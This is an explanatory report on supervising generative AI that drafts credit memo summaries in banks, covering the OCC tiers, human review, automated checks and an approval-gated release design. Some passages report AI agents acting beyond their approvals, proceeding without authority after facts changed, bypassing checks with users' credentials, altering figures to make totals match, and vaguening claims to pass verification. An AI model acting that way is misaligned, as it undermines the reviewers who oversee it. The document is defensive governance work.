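On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use generative AI. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence and doesn't imply anything beyond human ability. The framework (OCC, 2026) has sixteen components, ranging from human oversight to cybersecurity. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. It rates a simple program that can initiate payments as potentially riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

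The framework includes four illustrative risk tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reproduces them with examples, some of which concern lending:

| OCC tier | Illustrative profile | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Partly or fully autonomous action with high impact and little chance of reversal | Real-time credit decisions |
| 2, high | Direct action, or support that carries high weight in a decision, while a human monitors | AI-assisted underwriting |
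| 3, moderate | Reversible decision support with mandatory human review and limited data sensitivity | Internal document summarisation for credit memos |
| 4, low | Full human control, with no customer or financial data and no direct action | General questions from employees |

Summaries for credit memos are therefore a named example in the third tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is one in the second. The two are hard to separate in practice. A page describing the manufacturer's history is plainly a summary, but a DSCR of 1.50 that determines the risk rating looks more like high-weight decision support, especially if nobody recalculates it. The accounts of a private company, or the tax returns of an owner who guarantees the loan, may also be too sensitive to fit the description "limited data sensitivity". A summarising tool can also begin to do second-tier work without anyone reclassifying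 it.

The tier profiles describe what makes a use risky, and weak human control is one of those things. That is why Tier 2 mentions a human who monitors, while the less risky Tier 3 mentions mandatory human review. A bank could misread this difference to mean that riskier uses need less human involvement. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework assigns no fixed controls to any tier. A summarising tool used for credit memos fits Tier 3 partly because a person reviews its output before use. If that review is superficial, the bank loses one of its grounds for calling the risk moderate.

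Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors behind the OCC's tiers: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance, which includes whether the bank built the model or depends on a supplier. These factors classify a use of AI, such as summarising accounts for credit memos, while the inspection tiers above sort individual summaries within that use. A bank needs both because the same tool will produce summaries for a 12 million dollar loan and a 50,000 dollar one.

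The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches a system at work and can intervene. A review gate puts a human in the loop. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may adjust the level of human involvement to the volume of work as well as to the consequences. High volume makes it expensive to inspect everything in depth, but Greenberg Traurig also reports the framework's warning that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight.

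According to an article in the National Law Review, the OCC thinks a reviewer must have expertise, information, authority and capacity. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". They also advise banks to keep records of approvals and interventions, because a bank that relies on human review in its risk assessment may have to show that the review was effective.

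The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. According to Crowell & Moring, departing from it can't by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct. Under rules that took effect on 2 November 2026, such a finding requires an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. A missing review gate would seldom meet that standard alone, but weak checking that led to a series of badly underwritten loans might.

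State-chartered banks can consult a similar document. Steptoe notes that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued its own risk-based AI framework for state examiners in September 2026.

### When the bank says no

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, also requires lenders to notify applicants when they refuse credit. Both cover business credit, but the procedure depends on the applicant's size. A business with more than $1 million in annual revenue, such as the manufacturer, generally has to ask in writing for the reasons. Any reasons the lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones, so "Your application did not meet our internal standards" isn't enough.

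The gate should also cover summaries behind refusals, including those for applications that a banker wants to drop before writing a full memo. Suppose the manufacturer really did earn 6.0 million dollars from its ordinary business last year, but the summary presents nine months of EBITDA, 4.5 million, as the annual figure. The DSCR comes out at 4.5 ÷ 4.0 = 1.125, so the bank turns down a sound borrower and gives a specific but wrong reason, insufficient cash flow. Reviewers who look only for overstated earnings, or who see only memos that recommend approval, won't catch this error.

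The OCC has made the same connection. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the explainability factor in its tiers is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice. A claim that a reviewer has tied to a page in the accounts gives the bank much of that rationale.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 explaining that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to a complex algorithm. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a bank should confirm that a circular still stands before citing it in a policy. The regulation itself requires specific reasons, whether or not the circulars stand.

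### Europe and Singapore

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. In lending, these are systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

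Most corporate credit memos fall outside these rules because the borrower is a company. The exceptions will mostly involve sole traders and owners who give personal guarantees, since both are natural persons. If the bank uses AI to judge whether such an owner could pay, the high-risk entry may apply to that part of the work. The Act's exemption for systems that only perform a preparatory task might cover a tool that merely summarises the owner's tax return, but it is not available if the system profiles individuals. Legal 500 notes that Colorado's law on automated decisions about individuals, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may also become relevant when a bank underwrites a personal guarantee alongside a corporate loan.

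In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises DBS, proposed broader guidelines on AI risk management that would apply across an institution's uses of AI, including corporate lending. Banks would assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it, and the proposed controls include human oversight. Reliance is a useful addition to the OCC's factors. A tool that copies five numbers from an income statement is simple, but if nobody at the bank reads the statement any more, the bank relies on the tool completely.

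A bank could apply one review standard in all these places, based on the strictest text, but its legal duties would still differ. For example, the notice that an individual guarantor can demand in Colorado is not available to a packaging company in Ohio.

### Who should review

The OCC's four attributes work well as a job description for the reviewer. Expertise has to mean competence in credit, because someone trained only to match numbers would have approved the manufacturer's summary, including the insurance payment. Checking covenants takes a different skill, since a loan agreement can define EBITDA differently from the bank's template. The reviewer may need a lawyer's help with an unusual contract. One named person should still record the decision on the whole summary, because otherwise each specialist may assume that the other checked a difficult clause.

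A bank can test for this competence before giving anyone the role. It could give the candidate a past borrower's file and a summary with a known fault like the insurance payment, then see whether they find the fault and can work out how it affects the DSCR. A job title or years of service would be weaker evidence.

The reviewer also needs to be independent of the deal's sponsor, the banker who wants the loan to go ahead. At DBS, by one account, the relationship manager questions the draft. That is a sensible first step, since the relationship manager knows the borrower best and may notice that the draft omits a factory. But the relationship manager may also have a revenue target and a client waiting for an answer. Under maker-checker, the bank should treat whoever asked the model for the summary as its preparer, because software can't be accountable for what it wrote. Otherwise, a relationship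 manager who requested the summary could claim to be checking someone else's work.

Small banks will find this difficult, because a branch with three lenders may have nobody independent who understands commercial accounts. It could exchange files with another branch or send them to a central credit team. Either option would be slower, and the outside reviewer would know less about the local business but could still open the accounts and recalculate EBITDA.

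Another AI system shouldn't replace the expert reviewer. Morgan, whose employer sells automation, insists that the expert review come from a person. A second model can help by finding the right page or listing claims without citations, but it can't hold lending authority or answer for a decision. If it resembles the first model, it may well make the same mistakes.

Information means access to the borrower's whole file. If the screen shows only the passages the model cited, the reviewer can confirm what the summary contains but is unlikely to find what it left out. Capacity means enough time for the depth of inspection the tier requires, since a full inspection limited to fifteen minutes is in effect a light one.

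Authority is probably the easiest attribute to grant a reviewer on paper and the hardest to maintain. The reviewer must be able to reject a summary without the sponsor's consent, even if that makes the memo miss its committee date. If the sponsor disagrees, a senior credit officer outside the lending business should decide, with the source page in front of them. The sponsor shouldn't be able to seek a better answer from a second reviewer or have any say in the first reviewer's bonus.

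## Automated checks and where each failure is sent

Software can test much of a summary before the reviewer opens it, so a reviewer with three hours for the task shouldn't spend any of that time redoing division. The order of the tests matters because later ones rely on earlier ones. For example, software can't check whether page 64 supports a figure if page 64 is missing from the scan.

A check also needs more than two possible results. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for financial claims that can accept, reject or abstain. It rejects a claim only when a fixed rule establishes a violation, and it abstains when it lacks the evidence to decide. It accepts a claim only if every applicable check passes, so a correct sum can't make up for a missing source. For a bank, these results correspond to pass, fail and uncertain. The bank needs two more, timeout and system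 error, for checks that never finish.

### Documents and required fields

The first check tests whether the bank has all the documents and whether the software can read them. It can compare the file with a list of what the loan requires, look for gaps in the page numbers and flag pages with hardly any recognisable text. If a letter in the packaging manufacturer's file mentions four amendments to a loan agreement and the file holds three, the check should stop the process. It can't detect a missing amendment that no other document mentions. It can also pass a clean-looking page on which the scanning software has turned a 3 into an 8.

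*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) covers about 7,000 field checks from 200 applications and counts a failure to read or process a file as a separate kind of error. Banks should also count these failures separately, because otherwise a guarantee that the model failed to read could appear in the summary as "no guarantee".

When a fact is missing, the next step depends on whether the bank can find it elsewhere. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, tested both situations using 635 synthetic applications for small-business insurance. In some, a second source supplied the missing fact. In others, no source had it and the right answer was to refer the case to a person. A system with separate steps for diagnosing and looking up missing facts did better than a single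 prompt, especially on cases with missing information. The rulebook was also synthetic, so the accuracy may not carry over to real files, but the distinction between facts the bank can find elsewhere and facts it can't still applies.

The check on required fields looks for blanks in the bank's template, such as a missing reporting period or covenant. It doesn't catch a wrong covenant, and it can cause errors, because a model that has to fill every field may invent an entry. The template should accept "not found", along with the pages the model searched. The workflow should treat that answer as uncertain, not as a pass, because the missing fact may be in the documents, as the Home Depot memo showed.

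### Sums, units and periods

Arithmetic checks recalculate the ratios, add up the columns and compare totals across documents. For the manufacturer, software can add the payments in each repayment schedule and check whether they total 4.0 million dollars. These checks are easy to run and reliable, but they address a small part of the problem. Guan and colleagues examined 190 wrong answers by AI agents to questions about company finances, and only two were arithmetic errors. Another 145 involved missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. A language model classified the errors and no human checked the results, so the exact split is uncertain.

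In *FinVerBench* (2026), a rule-based checker raised no false alarms on 43 clean financial statements but missed errors that its rules didn't cover. Some language models found real differences between the visible lines of simplified statements and wrongly treated them as accounting errors. A borrower's accounts can produce the same false alarm if the breakdown lists the main costs but omits the small ones. A difference between the lines and the total is a failure only if the lines are supposed to be complete.

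The next check compares the unit, currency and period of each claim with those in the source. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that read a column of dollars as thousands and turned 542 dollars into 0.54 million. Another agent presented a first-quarter figure for Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year as the year-end figure. The actual year-end figure was about 18 percent higher. In a credit memo, that mistake would understate debt service and overstate the DSCR.

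This check would catch the summary that presented nine months of the manufacturer's EBITDA as a full year's. It can't catch an error in the column heading, and it may miss "in thousands" if the words appear only on an earlier page. It can also reject correct claims. Luo and colleagues found that their program sometimes compared a quarterly figure with full-year evidence.

### Finding the cited figure

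Once the units and dates agree, software can open each cited page and look for the figure. The bank has to decide how exact the match must be. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines 192 calculations by GPT-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small model. In 27 of them, the answer was right but the cited cells didn't support it. A rule that the quotation and figure must exactly match the cited place caught all 27, but it also rejected 33 of the 153 calculations with sound citations. A looser rule, which only required the number to be at the cited place, accepted 31 of those 33 and let through no additional unsupported calculations. The looser rule looks better for a bank, because a slightly misquoted row label doesn't affect a loan.

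Finding a number in the source doesn't show what it means. Zhu and colleagues asked how many shares in Take-Two Interactive, a video game company, the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is in the filing but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". It accounted for between 67.5 and 81.8 percent of the failing claims from each of three agents, which used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Most of the questions concerned shareholdings and executive pay, where this confusion is easy, so the proportion could be quite different for a manufacturer's accounts. Still, these recent models seldom miscopied a number.

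Checks on quoted text have the same limit. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, Möller (2026) located the quoted passage for 87.1 percent of 35,998 AI-generated review records, but notes that a match confirms only that the words are on the page.

### A second model as judge

To test meaning, a bank can give a second model the claim and the cited passage and ask whether one supports the other. Xu and colleagues did this with Jev, a model that returns a probability. The bank then needs a cutoff, a score below which the claim goes to a person as uncertain. Their results show the trade-off:

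| Cutoff | Accepted, of 192 | With sound citations | With unsupported citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 159 | 152 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 146 | 145 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 126 | 125 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 87 | 87 | 0 |

One case accepted at the 0.5 threshold had no clear label. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 removes the last unsupported citation but sends 58 more sound ones to a person. The looser matching rule, which needs no model, accepted 151 sound citations and two unsupported ones, so the judge added little on ordinary claims.

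A cutoff is meaningful only if the scores are calibrated, so that roughly 90 percent of claims scoring about 0.9 are right. Jev's scores were slightly too low by this measure. The largest group of calculations had an average score of 0.94, but 99 percent of them had sound citations.

Jev was well calibrated on ordinary claims but made serious mistakes on harder ones. Xu and colleagues moved citations to other cells that contained the same number. In one case, a stock index stood at 191 in both 2010 and 2011, and the new citation pointed to the wrong year. Jev accepted four of six clear errors like this at a cutoff of 0.8, some with scores near 0.95. It also withheld two of six harmless changes. When the researchers printed the column heading beside the cited number, Jev rejected all four errors it had accepted, but two valid citations fell just below the cutoff. A bank should probably show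 its judge the headings despite those two losses. In a further test on 36 new pages without the extra headings, Jev withheld 25 of the 53 sets of citations that a human reviewer considered sound.

A cutoff can also use the uncertainty of the model that produced the output. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. If the model gave its n words the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

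A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. For a choice between two options, entropy is usually 1 when they are equally likely and 0 when one has all the probability.

Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025), in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, applied entropy and perplexity to small-business loans. They trained five models to read financial reports of about 200 tokens and answer "fund" or "reject". For the best model, Llama 3 8B, they proposed accepting outputs with entropy below 0.164 and perplexity below 47.824, and sending the rest to experts. They gave no error rates for either group, so it is unclear whether the experts would receive the cases the model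 got wrong. The paper also gives entropy a range from 0 to 1 but reports a mean of 1.1 for this model, which is puzzling. All five models are small and now old, and none was used to write summaries.

A bank can use the same idea, but it needs its own numbers. It could take several hundred claims that reviewers have already inspected, group them by score and measure what share of each group was right. It should do this separately for each kind of claim, because a judge that is accurate on EBITDA may be inaccurate on covenants. It should also repeat the process whenever either model changes. In Möller's study, two models agreed on how to route only 75.8 percent of 182 cases, so replacing the judge could change many results. Even a well-chosen cutoff won't catch errors the model makes with high confidence, and the judge may make the same mistakes as the first model.

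False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a summary has 50 claims and one is wrong. A judge that catches 80 percent of wrong claims and flags 5 percent of right ones will raise 0.8 true alarms and 2.45 false ones on average, so only about a quarter of its flags will be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested software that looks for invented academic references, estimated that if 2 percent of references were invented, only 16.3 percent of even the best independent checker's flags would be correct. Reviewers need to know how often flags are wrong so that a few false alarms don't lead them to ignore the rest.

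### Credit policy and the Erste Bank test

The last check compares the draft with the bank's lending rules. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, describes a prototype from an internship at Erste Bank in Austria. The prototype checks corporate loan applications, which bankers prepare to support a lending decision, so it is unusually close to a credit memo check.

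The prototype used Claude Opus 4.8 in two stages. In the first, the model extracted rules about what an application must contain from the 90 paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending principles. Voboril ran this stage five times and kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs. All 16 rules that an expert had marked as critical appeared in all five runs. In the second stage, the model checked one application against one rule at a time and returned a verdict with a reason. The possible verdicts were compliant, non-compliant, policy exception (a permitted departure that the banker must document), missing information and manual review required. Because the stages are separate, a credit officer can correct the rules before anyone relies on them.

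Voboril tested the prototype with 396 checks across 11 real applications. The model marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant, 25 as missing information and 2 as needing manual review. It caught 11 of the 13 exceptions the bank already knew about. In one of the two misses, it identified the exception but marked it compliant because the application had already disclosed it. In the other, more worrying miss, the new loan had no covenants, but the application listed some from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't tell which loan they belonged to. The model also found exceptions that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral.

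This is a promising result from a small test. All 11 applications had known exceptions, so the test doesn't show how the checker would behave on clean ones. An expert examined only selected findings, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, though Voboril says the system tends to flag too much. The 106 verdicts other than "compliant" average almost ten per application, and some are about the same issue. The test also left out 38 related documents that the policy refers to. Voboril concludes that the prototype can't replace a full manual review.

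The prototype is also limited as a review gate because it reads the application but not the borrower's accounts. If a memo gives the manufacturer's DSCR as 1.50, a policy check will compare that figure with the required 1.25 and pass it without checking where it came from.

### The insurance payment goes through

The manufacturer's summary from earlier, which treated a one-off insurance payment of 1.2 million dollars as recurring earnings, would do well on these checks:

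| Check | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Pass | The accounts are complete and legible, including the note on page 88. |
| Required fields | Pass | The summary gives EBITDA, debt service, the DSCR and the period. |
| Arithmetic | Pass | 2.1 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 2.2 = 6.0, and 6.0 ÷ 4.0 = 1.50. |
| Unit, currency, period | Pass | Every figure is in dollars and covers the full year. |
| Cited figure | Pass | Each number is on the page the summary cites. |
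| Support, by a second model | Pass or uncertain | The income statement shows the earnings but not where they came from. |
| Credit policy | Pass | 1.50 is above 1.25. |

Only the second model might stop it. A strict judge might flag that the income statement doesn't label the earnings as recurring. It could reject the claim outright only if the software also gave it page 88, which the summary doesn't cite. Guan and colleagues report a similar weakness in their checker, which can accept a consistent answer built on the wrong financial item.

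A bank could add a rule that marks a summary "uncertain", and requires a person to read the notes, whenever income from outside the main business exceeds the margin by which reported EBITDA clears the DSCR floor. The manufacturer's reported EBITDA is 1.0 million dollars above what the floor requires, and its other operating income is at least 1.2 million, so the rule would send the summary to a reviewer with a question about that income. The software doesn't have to understand insurance for this to work. The rule would still miss a one-off gain within ordinary sales, such as a final large order from a customer that has since closed.

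### The routing table

Every result needs a destination, including results that nobody expected. The times below suit a hypothetical mid-sized bank.

| Result | Destination | Owner | Time limit | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on every check | Human inspection, at the tier set for the loan | Named reviewer | 2 working days | None |
| Fail: source missing or unreadable | Back to the borrower's file, before any drafting | Relationship manager | 5 working days | One new scan, then a request to the borrower |
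| Fail: claim contradicts its source | Back to the model with the source page, then to the reviewer | Credit analyst | 1 hour for the new draft | One new draft |
| Fail: breach of credit policy | Reviewer, then credit risk | Credit risk manager | 2 working days | None |
| Uncertain | Reviewer, with the open question at the top | Named reviewer | 2 working days | None |
| Timeout | Same check on the same draft, then a check by hand | Credit analyst | 10 minutes per attempt | Two |
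| System error | Support queue, while the summary waits | Technology support | 4 hours, then a check by hand | Two, after the repair |

When a time limit expires, the item goes to the owner's manager rather than moving forward. If a document is missing, the software has to start again from the first check. After any other failure, it should finish the remaining checks so that the reviewer sees all the problems together.

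A policy breach does not trigger a new draft because it may be a true fact about the loan. If the manufacturer's DSCR really is 1.20, the summary should say 1.20, and the bank should decide whether to make an exception. Asking the model for another draft could replace the correct ratio with a higher one.

A summary that passes the automated checks still goes to inspection, because passing means only that the software found none of the errors it looks for. *VeriFin* (2026) uses the term "false accept" for a wrong numerical claim that a checker approves. In the hardest test by Guan and colleagues, which used 357 multi-step answers, an ordinary language-model judge accepted 120 of the 190 wrong ones. FinVerify accepted only 21, but it accepted just 90 answers in all, so 23 percent of its passes were wrong. It also created a lot of human work by rejecting 65 of the 167 correct answers and abstaining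 on 33. The comparison is somewhat biased in FinVerify's favor, because it could consult filing tables that the judge didn't have. Both relied on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On questions where FinVerify had only a passage and a table to work from, which is closer to a private company's file, it had little or no advantage in avoiding false accepts.

### When a check doesn't finish

If a check times out or hits a system error, the summary must not continue. The rule should therefore be "continue only if every required check has a recorded result for this version". Under the rule "continue unless a check has failed", a summary whose checks never ran would continue because no failure was recorded. A person who does a stalled check by hand records the result in the same place.

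Timeouts are probably more common on long documents. A 200-page credit agreement with four amendments takes longer to process than a three-page tax return, so a system that approved summaries when their checks timed out would tend to exempt the most complicated loans. If the system instead fails closed and blocks those summaries, an outage the day before a committee meeting could delay several borrowers, and bankers will ask for the checks to be switched off. Staff can check the summaries by hand instead, which is slow but still keeps uninspected summaries out of credit memos.

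Recording an unfinished check as a failure of the summary would also be a mistake. In HALLMARK, flagging a reference whenever any one database of academic references had no match gave false alarms on 73 percent of genuine references, while relying on agreement between the same databases gave false alarms on 5 percent. A search may find nothing because it was a poor search, so in a credit file an empty result should normally count as uncertain.

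Only checks that returned no result should be retried. Xu and colleagues found that Jev's score for an identical input could vary by as much as 0.18 between runs. A claim that scores 0.75 might therefore clear a cutoff of 0.8 on the second or third attempt, with no change to the claim or its source.

### Why not redraft until everything passes?

Redrafting has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the manufacturer's repayment schedules are so confusing that each draft independently has a 10 percent chance of being right, an 80 percent chance of containing an error the checks catch, and a 10 percent chance of containing one they can't.

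| New drafts allowed | Passes and is right | Passes with a hidden error | Reaches the reviewer marked as failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| One | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With no limit on redrafts, every summary eventually passes and half of them are wrong. The process selects for drafts that satisfy the checks, whether or not they are right. It also hides from the reviewer that the model kept failing on this file, which would have been the most useful warning. The damage is slight on an easy file, but the bank doesn't know beforehand which files are easy. For example, if 90 percent of drafts are right and 2 percent contain a hidden error, unlimited redrafting raises the chance of a hidden error from 2 percent to about 2.2.

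Feedback can make the new draft better or worse than one written without it. A model given the correct page may well correct the figure, but one told only that a total doesn't match may change a number to make the total work, as happened in one pipeline for auditing financial documents.

Luo and colleagues propose a more careful version, a verify-and-revise loop that would run while the model is drafting. The model writes a draft, software extracts the claims and checks each against the sources, and any refuted or unverified claim goes back to the model with the evidence. The software then checks the revised claims. Luo and colleagues would cap the number of rounds and set a budget for the whole memo. If the sources don't contain the evidence, the claim could keep its "unverified" label, with a note that the model tried to revise it. They haven't tested the loop and say they don't know whether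 it would reduce the share of memos with an error.

In the proposal, the system releases a memo once no refuted claim remains or the remaining problems are small enough, and otherwise sends it to a person. A bank with a review gate would have to change this final step so that every memo goes to a person.

The loop could also lead a model to make a refuted claim vague instead of correcting it, because the program doesn't check opinions. For example, the model could replace "earnings cover debt service 1.50 times" with "earnings comfortably cover debt service", which would pass but be harder for the reviewer to test. The system should keep the earlier draft and show the reviewer every claim that the model changed or dropped after a failure.

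## Building a gate that blocks an uninspected summary

Before adding a summary to a credit memo, the software that writes to the memo must find an approval record and verify that it covers the exact text being added. If either check fails, the software must not write to the memo. The reviewer's screen will usually have an "Approve" button that adds a line to a log, but neither the button nor the log can keep a summary out of the memo. If the drafting software can write to the memo by itself, it can do so before anyone presses the button, or after someone has pressed it for a different draft.

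### Approval and permission to write

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to a change in who holds the login. The person who approved a change to a program used to hold the login that made the change, so nobody could make it without them. Now an AI agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change on another screen. A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't help much, because it doesn't identify the text she saw or the policy she applied.

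Commercial products have had this fault. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security notices for three AI agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the agent did something its approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed.

Telling the agent to check for a valid approval isn't enough either. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with the authorisation rule written in the prompt, then changed something the approval depended on. When they weren't told about the change, all five usually went ahead without authority, even when they could have looked it up. A bank should therefore put the check in the software that writes to the memo, where the drafting model can't skip it.

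### The states of a summary

Each version of a summary should be in exactly one state, and the workflow should permit only the moves in this table.

| From | To | Who or what makes the move | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Drafted | Drafting service | It records the source documents and the person who asked for the summary. |
| Drafted or edited | Checked | Checking service | Every required check has a recorded result for this version. |
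| Checked | Drafted | Workflow service | The routing rules send a failed draft back to the model. |
| Checked | In review | Workflow service | It assigns a reviewer who has authority for the tier and didn't prepare the summary. |
| In review | Accepted | Reviewer | The reviewer has recorded a finding for every claim that the tier requires. |
| In review | Rejected | Reviewer | The reviewer has given a reason. |
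| In review or accepted | Edited | Reviewer or preparer | The edit creates a new version, and any approval of the old one lapses. |
| Rejected | Drafted | Preparer | The new draft keeps a link to the rejected one. |
| Accepted | Drafted | Workflow service | A newer source document has arrived, or the credit policy has changed. |
| Accepted | Released | Release service | A valid approval record covers this version. |

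"Checked" means the automated checks have finished, so a summary with a failed check can still go to a reviewer. Only the release service can move a summary to "released", and only from "accepted". A summary whose reviewer never responds stays in review. Nobody can alter a released summary, so a correction has to start as a new draft.

Other industries already enforce this kind of sequence. Since 1997, the US drug regulator's rule on electronic records has required companies, where appropriate, to use system checks that enforce the permitted order of steps (FDA, 2024). It also forbids changes that hide earlier entries.

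### The guarded-commit design

In software, a commit is the step that makes a change permanent. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their "guarded commit" for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing an article or merging new code into a product. Applied to a credit memo, it would work like this:

1. The workflow service opens a transaction for one summary. It notes the policy version in force and the latest entry in the ledger, a list of decisions to which software can add entries but from which it can't remove any.
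2. The service fixes a map of every route from the draft to the memo. A validator confirms that each route crosses the required human step.
3. The service saves a snapshot of the evidence, meaning the draft, the source pages and the check results exactly as the reviewer will see them.
4. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the summary. The service adds that decision to the ledger, together with the reviewer's identity and a reference to the snapshot.
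5. The release service finds the entry, tests four conditions and writes the text to the memo. It can use each decision only once in a transaction.

The design works only if no software except the release service has permission to write to the protected parts of the memo. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding assistants often run with access to their user's passwords, so an agent could bypass the check. A drafting tool that runs under a banker's account could do the same.

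The four conditions deal with the route, the policy, the text and the reuse of old approvals.

Every route to release must pass through the gate that the summary's tier requires. If the packaging manufacturer's summary took the route for small loans, an analyst's approval wouldn't release it, because its tier requires approval from a senior credit officer. The workflow service records the route without input from the language model.

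The policy version must be the one that the service recorded at the start, so that an auditor can later see which rules the reviewer applied. But if the bank raises its DSCR floor from 1.25 to 1.30 while a summary with a ratio of 1.275 is waiting for release, the summary will still pass under the recorded version. *AI-GRACE* (2026) includes a design for payments that an AI agent prepares for a bank's clients, in which the execution service checks the current policy just before it pays. A bank can keep the audit record and still enforce its current policy by recording the original version and refusing release if that version is no longer in force.

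The released text must be the approved text, and the release service checks this by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a whole loan agreement. The same input always gives the same code, but even a small change gives a completely different one. For example, "DSCR 1.20" might produce a code beginning 7c1e and "DSCR 1.50" one beginning b903 (both codes are invented). With about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, an accidental match is practically impossible.

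The approval record stores the hash of the version that the reviewer accepted. Just before writing a summary, the release service hashes the text and compares the result with the stored hash. It has to calculate the hash itself because one supplied by the drafting software could belong to a different text. If the reviewer edits the summary, the record holds separate hashes for the text before the edit, the change and the result.

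In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, an untested architecture proposal, Brömme (2026) notes that matching hashes show only that two files contain the same bytes. They don't show whether the contents are true, who wrote them or whether anyone had authority to approve them. Brömme also recommends converting records to a fixed format before hashing. A word-processor file can store the time of the last save, so saving it without changing a word could change its hash and void the approval. The fixed format must keep everything that carries meaning. If it dropped the heading "in thousands", someone could change the units without changing the hash.

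An earlier approval can be reused only if the policy version and the relevant context match exactly and the original reviewer is still qualified. The service must also write a new record that links to the original decision, and that new record cannot itself be reused. In lending, a whole summary would seldom meet these conditions, but part of one could, such as the inspection of the manufacturer's main loan agreement when the company later asks to borrow for forklifts.

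The design also lets a bank's policy authorise an automatic rule in place of a person. A bank that has promised to inspect every summary has to turn this option off.

None of the four conditions tests whether the source documents are still the latest. The snapshot preserves what the reviewer saw, so an approval based on last month's accounts would still satisfy all four after new accounts arrive. Santos-Grueiro's version requires the facts behind an approval to be current at the time of the commit, and a bank should add this as a fifth condition.

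### What the approval record holds

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Hash of the summary | The release service compares it with the text it is about to write. |
| Hashes of the source documents | The release service compares them with the latest versions in the borrower's file. |
| Policy version and inspection tier | The release service confirms that the policy is in force and that the reviewer had enough authority. |
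| Preparer and reviewer, by personal account | The release service confirms that they are different people. |
| Decision and its meaning | An auditor can tell "inspected against sources" from "corrected the formatting". |
| Finding and source page for each inspected claim | A later reader can repeat the comparison. |
| Results of the automated checks | An auditor can see which warnings the reviewer had. |
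| Date, time and the previous version's hash | An auditor can follow the summary from draft to memo. |

The FDA rule similarly requires a signature to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the signature's meaning, such as review, approval or authorship. Companies must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, describes a control close to the release check. The system confirms at the point of release that the reviewer's identity is still attached to the information, for instance with a cryptographic checksum such as a hash.

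The ledger needs protection too. Brömme notes that a log can reveal tampering and still leave the bank relying on whoever runs it. If the team that runs the drafting software also administers the ledger, it could replace the entire ledger. NIST's options include keeping records on a separate system, writing them to media that nobody can overwrite, and requiring two people to authorise a deletion. A daily copy held by the audit department is probably enough for most banks.

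### How far the evidence goes

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design, but not in a bank or in daily use. They wrote 999 artificial workflow plans, some with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or a gate on only some routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so the test shows that the validator does what they intended, but not that it would find every route into a real memo system.

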